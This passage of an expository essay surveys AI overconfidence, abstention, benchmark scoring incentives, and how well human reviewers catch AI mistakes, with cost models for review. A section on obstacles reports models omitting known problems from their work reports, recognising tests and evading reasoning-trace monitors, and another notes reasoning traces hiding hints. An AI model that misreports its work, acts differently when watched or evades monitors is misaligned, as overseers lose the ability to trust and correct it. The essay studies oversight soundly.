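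For the models of 2026, there are reports from developers' own tests but few detailed measurements. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (February), thezvi noted that a higher effort setting could help but often turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer, which would fit the rise in o3-mini's confidence. In *GPT 5.5* (April), thezvi reported that the model gave overconfident answers more often than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests on typical conversations. OpenAI suspected that its measure was raising false alarms and planned to investigate. Neither report can replace a curve of error rate against coverage, and anyone who wants to rely on a current model's confidence would have to measure that curve on their own kind of question.

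### Questions that have no answer

Models should abstain, or decline to give a definite answer, on some questions, such as the warehouse problem without the number of lamps per box. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models do this on 20 sets of questions that include unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and reasoning training made models worse at it, by 24% on average. They got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models most.

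*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a study from August 2025, found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. As with Tsui's planted errors, the model seems to have the relevant information without acting on it.

This does not necessarily conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning made models' confidence more accurate, because their questions all had answers and their prompts always asked for a confidence level. A model may report 55% confidence when asked, but give the same answer without warning when nobody asks. A user who wants to hear about doubts may therefore need to ask for them in the prompt.

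When a question lacks a necessary fact, answering with a stated assumption can be more useful than declining. If a model writes "assuming 12 lamps per box, 33 crates", the user can see the assumption and correct it. The harm comes when the model writes only "33 crates", which hides the assumption from the user.

### Why tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Their argument has two parts, one for each of two stages in a model's development.

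The first part concerns initial training on large amounts of text. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not learned the date can't distinguish it from 364 plausible false ones. If it has to give a date, it will usually be wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that such errors arise from the same ordinary statistical pressures as mistakes in sorting true statements from false ones. Kalai and Vempala had earlier argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

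According to the second part, later training doesn't remove the guesses because most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a 10% chance of guessing right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by declining to answer. If developers choose the model with the highest score, they will choose one that guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

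Kalai and colleagues therefore want the organisers of the leading tests to change their scoring. They think that adding new tests for false claims would do little while the main rankings still reward guessing. The obvious change is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p gains on average

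p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point. With t = 0.9, it costs 9 points, and answering pays only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

Under ordinary scoring, the three models in the earlier table each answer all ten questions and get 7 points. When t = 0.9 and each model answers only when its stated confidence is above 90%, the first model gets four answers right and one wrong, for a score of 4 − 9 = −5 points. The model that always states 70% declines every question and gets 0. The model that states 95% only when it is right still gets 7 points.

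Some newer tests already penalize errors in other ways. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, gives a document zero on its main measure if it contains a material factual error, such as an invented citation, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A model that is unsure of a citation can therefore score higher by leaving it out, if the document still meets every requirement.

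The argument is still influential. A revised version appeared in April 2026 as "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations", according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026). *The Missing "I Don't Know"* also proposes its own changes to benchmarks so that they reward well-judged abstention.

### What the scoring argument leaves out

A penalty for wrong answers gives developers a reason to make models decline, but it doesn't enable a model to tell which answers to withhold. The first model in the example would have scored higher by declining every question. On the Omniscience Index, which also penalises wrong answers, only four of the 40 models had a positive score. If declining scores zero there, the other 36 could have done at least as well by declining every question.

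The argument also applies only to mistakes that come with some doubt. A heavier penalty would have stopped the agent that miscounted a network's edges from answering only if it could detect that its count was unreliable. Tsui attributes uncorrected errors to ordinary training data containing too few corrections, a cause unrelated to how tests award points.

A guess can't earn a point on a question that has no right answer, so the scoring of ordinary tests explains the results of AbstentionBench only if the habit of guessing carries over from questions that do have answers. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning from checkable answers, like the tests, sometimes rewards a guess but never rewards "I don't know". But in that case, developers would also have to change the reward in training, and new scoring rules for public tests would matter only if they led developers to do so.

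Kalai and colleagues go further and claim that the problem can only be addressed by changing how existing tests award points. GPT-5 is some evidence against this. OpenAI released it in August 2025, a month before the paper appeared, and it already declined to answer far more questions than o3 did. Evidently, a developer can reduce guessing without waiting for the tests to change. But GPT-5 gave slightly fewer right answers than o3 in total, so a ranking by accuracy alone would have placed it below o3, as Kalai and colleagues would predict.

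No single penalty for wrong answers suits every user. Someone collecting ideas for a product name loses almost nothing from a bad one, while a pharmacist checking a dose might want a confidence threshold of 99.9%, which corresponds to a penalty of 999 points. Test designers could state the penalty in each question and measure whether the model adjusts. This would suit users better than a fixed level of caution, though a model would have to be very well calibrated to apply the 99.9% threshold.

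### Obstacles that models leave out of their reports

An agent's report on its own work can mislead even when the agent has detected a problem. Suppose an agent has to total a company's spending from twelve monthly files and can't open the March file. It estimates the March figure from the other months, then reports the annual total without mentioning the estimate. The failed attempt to open the file was already in the agent's record, so the agent didn't need to discover an error.

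OpenAI tested for this behaviour before it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. According to a passage thezvi quotes from the system card (the developer's safety report on a model), both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

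The passage gives no rates, so the behavior may still be rare, or the increase may be large enough to affect everyday use. It does show that this kind of honesty doesn't automatically improve as models become more capable. The decline hasn't been steady either, because in April GPT-5.5 presented partial answers as complete much less often than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, according to the newsletter.

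The same system card describes two other behaviours that make the omissions harder to measure and to catch. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If it reports more carefully in tests than in ordinary work, OpenAI's measurements will understate the problem. It was also better, in some tests, at evading systems that monitor its reasoning trace. Developers would naturally look in the trace for an obstacle that is missing from the report, and most users can't see the full trace.

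The incentive to overstate success may resemble the incentive to guess. If a grader sees only the final report, a confident claim that the task is finished can score higher than an accurate report that it isn't. A training process that checked reports against the record of what happened would remove that advantage, at least for obstacles that appear in the record.

Users can make the same comparison. The software that runs an agent can log every failed command and missing file, and display the list beside the agent's report whether or not the agent mentions them. In the spending example, the log would show that the March file never opened, but not that the agent had misread a figure in the April file or wrongly assumed that all twelve files used the same currency.

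## How well do people catch the mistakes that remain?

When neither a program nor a log can reveal a mistake, a person is usually the last check before somebody acts on the answer. People can catch mistakes that models miss, because people and models tend to get different questions wrong. But in experiments, reviewers miss many mistakes, often while feeling highly confident, and seeing a model's suggestions can make them worse at spotting its errors.

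### Different questions, different mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions in eight datasets. Many of the questions resemble AI oversight work, such as judging whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it, or whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive. Others cover facts, cultural knowledge and logic puzzles. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

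Without help, people got 62.5% of the questions right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall. Gemini's correctness was more closely correlated with Sonnet's (0.60) than people's was (0.41). A checker that makes different mistakes from the model can be useful even if it isn't more accurate.

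It is harder to tell when to believe the person. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the two answers, most of them based on confidence. Even when they picked, in hindsight, the best rule for each combination of model, dataset and confidence measure, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two sources. They also left out datasets on which models scored 70% or more, so people would probably correct a much smaller share of a leading model's answers in ordinary work.

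### What happens when the model helps

The researchers then gave other raters one of two kinds of help. Some raters saw up to three answers suggested by Sonnet, in random order, each with a short argument but no indication of Sonnet's confidence. For the others, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. This is because two large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. They are easier to see in a table of how many questions people would get right out of 1,000.

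| | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

With Sonnet's suggestions, people correctly answered 48 more of the questions Sonnet got right and 56 fewer of those it got wrong. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With Gemini's help, accuracy similarly rose by 11.5 points on the questions Gemini got right and fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it got wrong. Overall accuracy rose only because Gemini was right more often than not.

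If the aim is for people to give more accurate answers, Gemini's help worked slightly. But a reviewer can improve on a model's accuracy only by catching its mistakes, and both kinds of help made people worse at that. On detailed plans that a robot should have refused, people were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's help.

Showing several answers was meant to help people notice when the model's top answer was wrong, but it rarely did. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so something else must have made the wrong answers more convincing, perhaps the arguments that came with them.

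In one of these questions, an assistant told a user that people in their demographic were less likely to have eating disorders, which assumed that the user was male. When the user asked about this, the assistant said it had no information about their gender. All three people who had no help recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet argued that the statement was truthful, and two of the three people who saw its suggestions agreed.

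These comparisons have weaknesses. The researchers collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random. They also compared people with the answers Sonnet and Gemini gave on their own, which could differ from the suggestions people saw. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people. This may partly explain why Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions, but it can't explain the losses on the robot plans.

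### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and psychologists studied it long before language models existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task. Some had a usually reliable computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer failed to report an event, these students missed it about 41% of the time, while students without the computer missed about 3%. When the computer recommended a wrong action, most students took it, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

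Reviewers may miss errors that an AI checker didn't flag if they look only at the flagged passages, and they may accept the model's mistakes if they read its answer before forming their own view.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how agents can make this worse. When an agent asks for permission at every step, users get into the habit of clicking "approve" without paying close attention. They may also lose the skills needed to check the work because they no longer do it themselves. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the person who has to step in when the machine fails has had the least practice. The paper's argument is based on earlier research and includes no new measurements, so it doesn't show how quickly these skills fade.

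### Code that passes its tests

People who supervise agents don't just accept whatever they see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic test in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the test but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

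One task was to calculate a club member's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed the mistake. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the code would have shown the full charge instead of a zero balance.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required test, so inactivity explains few of the 43 misses. These broke down as follows:

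| What happened | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required test | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent defect, they had never run a test that could have revealed it. Dissanayake and colleagues overstate this in their conclusion when they write that participants "never produced the one piece of evidence" that would have exposed the defect. Participants did produce such evidence in 35 of the 71 cases.

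Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling whether they had caught a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. In the first half of the session, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. However, people used the scale differently, so these ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person.

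Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewers find more defects. In the study by Shi and colleagues, help from a model often made people take much longer without making them more accurate.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. The defects also varied in difficulty. Participants caught the refund error 75% of the time and an error in another task only 8% of the time, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects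 the researchers planted.

### When faults are rare

A third of the tasks in that experiment had a silent defect. In real work with a good model, a reviewer might look at a hundred correct answers before reaching a wrong one. People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In a rough imitation of baggage screening, people looked for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They gave up searching too soon because there was so little to find.

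A more reliable model can still leave fewer undetected mistakes, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. In 1,000 images, missing 7% of 500 tools leaves 35 undetected, while missing 30% of 10 tools leaves three. The number of undetected tools falls by a factor of only about 12, although the number of tools falls by a factor of 50. A reviewer's detection rate on a test batch full of planted errors will therefore overestimate the share of rare errors they catch in normal work.

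The percentages come from quick visual searches and won't carry over directly to reading code or contracts. There is some evidence that people supervising agents also become less attentive. In the coding study, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had visibly failed its test, but one of 11 when they had done one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and their tasks may have been harder, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Over the whole session, participants caught about the same share of silent defects after seeing a visible failure (40%) as before it (39%).

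### Does reading the reasoning help?

A reasoning trace seems to give a reviewer more to check than an answer alone. But it helps the reviewer catch a mistake only if it contains the reason the answer is wrong and the reviewer notices it.

Reasoning traces often leave out what produced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor believed the answer was A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Someone reading the other traces would have found an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint. Both models date from early 2025, and later models' traces may mention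 such influences more or less often.

A complete trace can also fail to reveal the fault, as with the agent that miscounted the edges of a network in a picture.

Readers often miss errors even when they are visible in a model's written reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a picture, a description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour in it was acceptable. The researchers had altered many of these texts by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail. Each person read one text and said whether it contained an error.

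| Reasoning text | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Missing steps were also the most common fault in six models' unaltered reasoning. Models given the same checking task were much worse at detecting missing steps than the other two faults, so a second model is unlikely to catch the missing steps that people overlook.

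At these rates, having people check the texts would only modestly reduce the share that are faulty. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts have a missing step and the rest are sound. Readers would report an error in about 39 of the faulty texts and about 140 of the 900 sound ones. Of the texts they passed, 7.4% would still be faulty, compared with 10% before the check.

Readers who agreed with the model's verdict were less likely to report an error in its reasoning. They also reported fewer errors when the model used a confident tone, with words such as "clearly" and "definitely". The effect of tone was large enough to reduce a detection rate of 50% to about 38%. The tone didn't make readers trust the model more, so asking them how much they trusted it would not have revealed the drop in detection.

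Moral questions are especially hard to check, as Park and colleagues point out, because readers can't look up the answer and have opinions of their own. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used arithmetic, factual and logic questions instead. They had GPT-5 present its reasoning in six formats, planted errors in some of the texts, and asked 50 people to find them. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the question into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also raised more false alarms on sound reasoning in the formats they preferred, and they trusted those formats without much wish to verify them.

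The texts in this experiment averaged fewer than four steps. A real trace can run to thousands of words, with dead ends and repeated checks, and most users of commercial models see only a summary. The results are therefore more useful for deciding how a developer should write a summary for reviewers than for judging whether reviewers could use the full trace.

### More work than reviewers can read

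The people in these experiments had a single answer to examine and time to do it. Reviewers at a company that uses AI to produce more work may not have the time or energy to examine each answer that carefully.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Programmers there submit each code change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on before approving it. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% were labeled as written by AI. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

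| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and approved most of the additional work without it. Some may have read a change carefully and had no comments, so the figures don't measure exactly how much attention each change received.

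The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and He and colleagues found no rise in follow-up fixes that they could link to AI-written code. Human reviewers may not have been catching much before, or the AI tools may have caught the same faults. But undone changes and follow-up fixes reflect only the faults that somebody has noticed, and some defects may take longer to surface if reviewers look less closely. The researchers also had no data on incidents or on how hard the code had become to maintain. Their results are good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse at this company, but only weak evidence that human review was unnecessary.

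Other programmers report similar pressure. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers reported more work from AI-written pull requests, and 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. AI review tools do not clearly relieve the pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up, though they said the tools improved quality and speed. This comparison may hide a benefit, because developers with the heaviest load may be more likely to adopt the tools.

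### What made people better at it

The largest improvement in the coding study came halfway through, after the researchers showed participants the results for their first three tasks. Participants had fixed 27.8% of the silent defects before this and 51.4% afterwards. More of their checks addressed a requirement of the task, and they were better at recognising what the results of those checks meant, though they didn't check more often. Everyone received the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice. A company could give its reviewers similar feedback by planting known errors in the work they review and telling them which ones they missed. Reviewers would then also encounter errors more often.

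Using several reviewers can also help if they work separately. Shi and colleagues report how often individual people without help were right and how often the most common answer among three people was right.

| Kind of question | One person | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge | 60.2% | 71.0% |
| Facts that take some searching | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Safe and unsafe robot plans | 82.9% | 84.7% |
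| Deceptive messages | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| Which of two replies a user preferred | 47.0% | 46.1% |

A vote among several people removes mistakes that differ from person to person but leaves those that most of them share, as it does with repeated runs of a model. Voting raised accuracy by about ten points on questions of fact but barely at all on deception, where a person judging alone was right less than half the time.

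Help from a model can make people much more accurate on topics that they know little about and the model knows well. On questions about when laws or medical facts justify treating groups differently, both kinds of help raised people's accuracy by more than 30 points. Sonnet alone did far better on these questions than people without help, so the gain came mostly from people adopting right answers and isn't evidence that they became better at catching wrong ones.

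One way to keep reviewers' judgement independent is to show them the evidence a model has gathered without its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study by Rishub Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence but no verdict. Shi and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's. Both designs require more work from reviewers, so they will be hard to adopt in a company whose reviewers already have twice as much to read.

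## How can one decide whether a task needs human review?

When reviewers can't read everything carefully, a company has to choose what they should read. The choice depends on the model's error rate, how much harm a mistake would do, how likely a reviewer is to catch it, and how much the review costs.

### Does a review pay for itself?

Suppose a model gets a task wrong with probability p, and a mistake that nobody catches costs L. A reviewer catches a share d of the mistakes, and each review costs c. On average, a review prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it pays if

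p × d × L > c.

Suppose a model prepares payments and gets 2% of them wrong. An uncaught mistake costs $5,000, reviewers catch 60% of mistakes, and a review costs $40. Each review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60, which is more than it costs. If reviewers catch only 20% of mistakes, a review prevents an average loss of $20, which is less than it costs, even though the model's error rate is the same.

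By the same formula, review is worth its cost when the error rate is above c / (d × L). In the example, this threshold is 1.3% when reviewers catch 60% of mistakes and 4% when they catch 20%. If they catch every mistake, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the loss from a mistake, or 0.8%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses this simplest version. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a version that allows for mistakes that remain after review, which agrees with the formula above.

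Reviewers can also make correct answers wrong. If they wrongly change 0.5% of the correct payments, and each change also costs $5,000, they add an average loss of $24.50 per payment. The benefit of a review then falls from $60 to $35.50, which is less than the review costs. Lonkar therefore wants companies to count unnecessary changes separately from the mistakes that reviewers catch or accept.

The share of mistakes that reviewers catch depends on how long they look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find a fault. In its example, a fault takes 10 minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and leads to 600 minutes of lost time later if not. To minimise the total time, a reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts are faulty, about 4 minutes if 2% are, and none if fewer than 0.85% are.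 At either of the two higher rates, 0.85% of all drafts still go out with a fault. A better model would therefore save this reviewer time without making the finished work more accurate, until it became good enough to use unchecked. This exact result depends on the assumed search process.

If the estimate of p is wrong, the calculation can give the wrong answer. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 40 short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of the briefs, and 9 of the 40 went out with a wrong figure. The experiment tested an AI reviewer, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

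### Is the model worth using at all?

In the payments example, reviewers miss 40% of the mistakes, so the average loss after review is 0.4 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $40 per payment. The table adds the cost of the review to this loss.

| Average cost per payment | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Model without review | $100 | $100 |
| Model with review | $80 | $120 |

Suppose the model saves $90 per payment compared with having a clerk do the work, after allowing for the clerk's mistakes. If reviewers catch 60% of the model's mistakes, the company gains $10 per payment by using the model with review. If they catch 20%, the company loses money with or without review and should leave the work to the clerk. So when review costs more than it saves, the company may do better to stop using the model for the task than to use it without review.

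The comparison with unaided work can also start from time. Lijo divides the time that a tool saves by the additional mistakes it lets through. He applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The model saved 11.5 minutes per task and added 24.5 wrong answers per 100 tasks, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer cost less than

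11.5 / 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes

to put right later. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the same division works for any model once someone has measured the two differences.

### The cost of checking professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, measured how long it takes to review a model's work on professional tasks. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote the tasks based on their own work, and the cost analysis uses 220 of these tasks. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes. Other experts compared the model's work with the human expert's without being told which was which. The model's win rate is how often they preferred its version.

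In the simplest workflow, an expert has the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task over if it isn't good enough. If the model takes M minutes, the review R, the expert's own work H, and the model's win rate is w, the average time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H.

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the comparisons, so the average is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, which saves the expert 44 minutes out of 404. The table shows how many times faster each model made the work. A figure below 1 means the model made the work slower.

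| Model | Win rate | Counting only the model's time | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

With one try, the model saves time only if its win rate exceeds (M + R) / H, which is about 28% here. GPT-4o fell far short of this, so experts would have spent more time reviewing its failures than they saved on its successes. The last column assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. That is too optimistic if the model keeps making the same mistake, although an expert could improve the prompt between attempts.

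The 1.12 speedup for GPT-5 is probably too low for many offices. It is calculated as if the expert starts again whenever the model's version is worse, but other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing versions "acceptable but subpar". Lijo calculates that GPT-5 would make the work 3.56 times as fast if none of the failed drafts needed repair. Even a perfect model that answered instantly could make it at most 404 / 109 ≈ 3.7 times as fast, unless review became faster. An ordinary review may take less than 109 minutes, however, because that figure comes from graders who were comparing two pieces of work.

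The analysis also assumes that reviewers catch every unsatisfactory draft, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing versions as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is at most about 2% of all its work. A review cost $86 on average. If reviewers caught 60% of the catastrophic mistakes, these alone would justify the review once one of them cost more than about

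$86 / (0.02 × 0.6) ≈ $7,200.

The models in this analysis are more than a year old. Newer ones win more often on some kinds of work, but they still fail most attempts on hard spreadsheet tasks. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tested 20 model configurations in September, and the best, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated companies, the effort of checking may limit the use of AI more than the number of errors does. Copying fields from a form takes much longer than comparing the copy with the original, so a model can save time even if someone checks every field. But on a question of judgement, a reviewer may have to think through nearly the whole problem again.

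### When the average loss is a poor guide

The formula treats a guaranteed loss of $50 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million as equal, but a company may not survive losing $50 million.

Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year, and on each task it has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying irreplaceable records, which would cost the company $50 million. A $40 review that catches 60% of such mistakes prevents an average loss of $30, so by the formula it isn't worth doing. But reviewing every task would cut the company's chance of ruin each year from about 1% to about 0.4%. Its owners may be glad to pay $400,000 a year for reviews that prevent an average loss of $300,000, just as people buy fire insurance that costs more than their average loss from fire.

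Money can't undo a death or the release of private medical records. For harms like these, a company can instead set a limit on how often the mistake may happen. Lonkar proposes such limits for financial documents. The system has to meet a separate limit for each critical item, such as the amount or the account number, even if its average score is high.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether mistakes happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess 10,000 loan applications a month, and each has a 1% chance of being wrongly refused. If the mistakes are independent, the bank will wrongly refuse about 100 people every month. If they all come from one fault that appears in one month out of a hundred, it will wrongly refuse all 10,000 applicants that month and nobody in the others. The average is the same, but a complaints department set up for 100 cases a month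 couldn't handle the bad month. If other banks use the same model, refused applicants can't easily get a loan elsewhere, a danger that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how much of this risk remains when the models differ. They had seven models make trading decisions in 64 market scenarios and looked at the part of each decision that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. If this part has variance σ² in each model and an average correlation of ρ between models, the average over N models has a variance of

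(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ².

Only the first term shrinks as N grows, so the variance, which was 0.021 for a single model, could not fall below 0.010 however many such models were used. The correlation was stronger among more capable models, as it was for the shared wrong answers on public leaderboards.

In a simulated market, AI traders kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. But in markets made up entirely of AI traders, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline when every trader received the same false commentary. The simulations used older models, with only five runs per condition in the comparison with random traders and three in the test of false commentary. Ross and colleagues leave open whether other fields would show the same pattern.

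A fault that affects every case is easy to find early. If all 10,000 of the bank's decisions are wrong and a reviewer has an independent 60% chance of catching each mistake, the reviewer has a 99% chance of finding the fault in the first five decisions. So it makes sense to review the first cases after any change before letting the rest through, even if reviewing every case all year would not be worthwhile.

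### How many clean trials does it take?

All these calculations need an estimate of p, and a very low error rate is hard to establish. If a model errs with probability p, its chance of completing n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no errors can rule out, at 95% confidence, any error rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives an upper limit of

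p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised it in medicine in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might take a record without adverse events as proof of safety.

| Trials without an error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
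| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A model that fails one time in seven can still complete twenty runs without an error. To claim an error rate below 0.1%, a company needs about 3,000 trials without an error, and a person has to check each one carefully. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing this test. A test that allows one error needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

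Few tasks need an error rate that low. In the payments example with reviewers who catch 60% of mistakes, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 1.3%. Establishing that the rate is below this level takes about 225 trials with no errors, which is feasible for an office that processes hundreds of payments a week but much harder for a firm that produces ten valuations a year.

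Using the upper limit as a best estimate can distort a decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes how Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper limit for the rate of false alarms gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. A best estimate of that rate, based on everything known about the test, gave 5.3%, so the apparently cautious figure made the disorder look less likely.

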